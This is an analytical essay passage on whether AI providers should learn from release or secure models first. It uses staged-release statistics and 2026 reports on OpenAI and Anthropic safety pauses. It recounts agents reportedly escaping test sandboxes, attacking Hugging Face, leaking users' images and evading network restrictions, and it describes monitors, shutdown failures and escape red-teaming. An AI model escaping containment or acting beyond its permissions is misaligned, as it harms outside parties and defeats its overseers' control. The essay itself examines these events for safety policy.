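Many of the failures a provider learns from harm people outside the company. Most users of a new model have not agreed to take part in a test, and the victims of a fraud or an attack may never have used the model at all. Defenders can reply that delay also deprives people of benefits, such as useful medical advice, and that every complex product has some faults that appear only in use. A provider can reduce the harm to users with volunteers, small pilots and quick rollbacks. This reply is good when the people at risk are informed adults who benefit from the product, but weaker when they are children or bystanders. It would be more convincing if injured people could count on compensation. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply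 with new AI laws, as thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Compensation does not help with harm that nobody can repair, such as a pandemic started with a model's help. OpenAI accepts part of this objection. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among its criteria for risks that need preparation in advance. For models at the critical threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. The best reply is therefore that providers should use iterative deployment for faults they can repair and require working safeguards beforehand for the rest. But a provider can't always tell whether its safeguards work. Anthropic's classifiers for biological and chemical weapons had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed.

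Lessons from weak models may also fail to carry over to strong ones. Developers cannot learn how to contain a model that can escape a test environment by studying one that cannot. OpenAI notes that test settings that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. Defenders of learning from release can answer that frequent, small steps keep each model similar to the one before it, so a lesson only has to hold for one step. But the size of each step depends on the pace of progress. If models improve twice as fast and the company releases them at the same intervals, each step is twice as large. Even gradual improvement can take a model past the point where an old safeguard works. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its models had improved quickly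 at cybersecurity and that its safety assumptions had not been strong enough.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot correct a mistake in them, because nobody can recall the copies. It can, however, look for the worst case before publishing. OpenAI says a developer should consider how a malicious person could modify the model, including by training it further. A developer could also offer the model through an API first and publish the weights only after a long period of use. Both measures help, but people may discover new ways to modify a model years later, so open release needs a larger margin of safety than release through an API.

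### A staged release in numbers

Many of these replies rely on starting with few users. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 50,000 chance of harming each user, independently of the others. The chance that it harms at least one of n users is then 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)ⁿ.

| Stage | Users | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Wider release | 100,000 | 2 | 86% |
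| General release | 1,000,000 | 20 | Almost 100% |

The pilot has an 82% chance of missing the fault even if the provider hears about every case. If only one affected user in four complains, the chance of revealing the fault falls from 18% to about 5%.

Learning from release is tolerable when the fault is minor, such as a voice assistant that sometimes produces gibberish. About 20 of the first million users are annoyed, some of them complain, and the provider repairs the model. If the product later reaches ten million people, the repair spares about 180 others. Finding the fault before release might have required hundreds of thousands of tests, which would be a poor use of a safety team's time.

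The same numbers are unacceptable if each case is a catastrophe. OpenAI sets its threshold for a systemic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, about the same as California's legal threshold for a catastrophic risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Twenty such incidents could kill more than 1,000 people. A provider that stopped after the first incident would prevent the other 19, but it would have discovered the fault only after more than 50 people had died. It would also probably have approved the general release because the pilot had no incidents.

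For a release to a million users to have less than a 1% chance of causing even one catastrophe, the rate would have to be below about 1 catastrophe per 100 million users. By the rule of three, a provider would need to observe about 300 million users without a catastrophe to establish this, 300 times as many as the release was meant to reach. The provider therefore needs other evidence, such as tests of whether the model has the dangerous ability and attempts to break the safeguards that would stop someone from using it.

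A small first stage still reduces catastrophic risk because it limits how many people can trigger the fault. In the example, stopping at 10,000 users leaves an 18% chance of disaster instead of near certainty. The provider can lower that chance further by admitting only people it has checked, who are less likely to be criminals. But the provider then learns even less about what criminals would do with the model, so a pilot without incidents among trusted customers is poor evidence that the model is safe to open to everyone.

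### Harm before release

Danger can begin before customers get access, which the example doesn't account for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did serious damage during an internal cybersecurity test. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), they escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment for testing models, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to stop it. It later acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents under test had acted without permission on the internet. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users.

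None of this required a model to be released, so limiting the first group of customers would not have prevented it, and a safety review just before launch would have come too late. Other companies have the same problem. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks were emerging earlier, during model development, and that progress had outpaced several practices for managing those risks.

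OpenAI announced stronger isolation and monitoring on 18 August. On 20 September, a model in training again got past its network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The known consequences were much smaller than in July. However, Kahn reported that Transluce had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Kahn also reported that OpenAI had not responded to questions about this.

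The September breach is a useful test of the August changes because OpenAI had not designed them around it. Detection worked well. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert. In August, OpenAI said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. By that standard, the run apparently continued for about two hours too long.

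OpenAI has also run the recorded July activity through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying that attack, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar ones. The September failure also shows that an early alert has limited use if the company cannot stop the model promptly.

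California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that the company put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reported. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI had those priorities. The number of incidents alone would not prove that it did, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents.

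### What OpenAI changed

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then decided which kinds of work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

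Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor all training and testing that involved tools. In the new system, classifiers first examine the model's internal activity at every step of its output. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and reasoning and can alert staff.

Separately, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model at this level could find unknown weaknesses in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security standard, and promised to have government agencies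 and independent organisations test the model before release.

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it began with a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days. Such a short stage gives a provider little time to learn about rare faults. The more important restriction was on the model's full cyber abilities, which Axios reported would be available only to a small group of testers. OpenAI could therefore learn from ordinary use of Astra without giving everyone its most dangerous skills.

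OpenAI paused again in response to the September breach, stopping training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions show that OpenAI will slow down somewhat for safety, at least after a public failure. Neither stopped development for long, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

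OpenAI announced a three-stage process on 18 November in which it evaluates both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | OpenAI trains and tests it | Isolation, no live internet access during training, and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees use it for practical work | Monitoring of all use with tools, with more reliance on the model's own behaviour |
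| External use | Customers and the public use it | The model's training, along with classifiers and other controls on the whole system |

The order reflects how much OpenAI knows about a model. Early in training, OpenAI has little evidence that the model will behave as intended, so it relies on limiting what the model can reach. It gives the model more access as the evidence improves.

Internal use is a small form of iterative deployment. In July, for instance, OpenAI paused staff access to a model because of failures that became known before any customer could encounter them. Employees know they are using an experimental system, and the company can watch them more closely than it could watch the public. But employees are unlikely to use a model as criminals or distressed teenagers would, so OpenAI can still learn from release. Internal use also creates a separate risk because, as OpenAI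 acknowledges, it can give an advanced model access to sensitive systems.

OpenAI admits that a more capable model might break through several layers of isolation, so it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their limits or contact agents that should be off limits to them. According to 凤凰网, monitoring now automatically pauses a run when a model reaches the live internet, and a model in frontier research stops producing output even if the central control system fails. These safeguards directly address the most worrying part of the September breach, but OpenAI has not published an independent test of them.

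The proposed standard of evidence is higher too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case as thorough as those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. Since the company does not yet know how to produce a case that thorough, much depends on what it does when the documentation is incomplete.

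OpenAI reports that all this has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", in addition to the computing power that monitoring uses. Amelia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also spoke of an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI. That concern can encourage better defences, but it can also make a company reluctant to wait, since a competitor may reach the same abilities first.

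### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic slowed down at an earlier stage. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had postponed pre-training (the first and most general stage of training) of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. That pause will last until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

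Anthropic is using the delay partly to make its models harder to steal. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive work, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others. Before adopting major new training methods, it will also assess whether they make models less safe or harder to monitor. Anthropic can do all of this without releasing another model, and it can still learn from the models it already sells.

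Amodei called six weeks substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six months to a year. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably already lost much of a lead of several months by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June.

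The same post argues that outsiders cannot verify the new delay, because Anthropic alone knew the original date and decides when its safeguards are good enough. The author believes that Anthropic did move the date, since its 26 October filing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. But he points out that the delay hardly affected the products on sale. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

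Investors did not treat the announcement as bad news. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though some of the rise may have come from index funds that had to buy the stock. The criticism about verification is fair. Anthropic could answer much of it by letting METR, which already works inside the company, publish the planned and actual dates and the conditions for starting.

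### Disagreement about slowing down

Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Thezvi found no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. This criticism is serious because a promise to stop is hard to rely on unless the company specifies what evidence would make it stop.

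Thezvi also doubts Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while showing other companies that responsible practices are possible. Amodei says competitors become more interested in a safety practice when job candidates give it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. Thezvi accepts that this happens, but thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate, so spreading them does not make up for speeding up the AI race.

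Others object to slowing down, or at least to a law requiring it. Amodei wants Congress to block companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of ability unless their safety and security have improved to match. He argues that voluntary action is not enough because one careless company could endanger the public even if the rest behaved well. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea, Freedom Bunker reported. He argued that officials with the power to shut down AI could misuse it, and that companies with large legal teams would shape the rules to keep out competitors.

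Those are good reasons to limit a regulator's powers, allow appeals and exempt small developers, but they do not show that the most capable models are safe enough to develop at full speed. Le Pogam's objection applies only to legal limits, because a company that delays its own training gives officials no new power.

Google has kept releasing models at a faster pace, with four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, although one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. The releases alone do not show that Google was careless, because it may have good safeguards that it has described less publicly. But Anthropic and OpenAI risk falling behind Google while they wait, which gives both a reason to keep their delays short.

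President Trump opposes both a slower pace and binding rules, but most Americans seem to disagree with him. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which 67% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and four in five wanted the government to keep safety rules even if they slowed development. These views matter because the public would suffer much of the harm from a severe failure, and few people have agreed to take that risk, though polls can't establish how dangerous the models are. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. After the November elections, the Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House, so they would need substantial Republican support.
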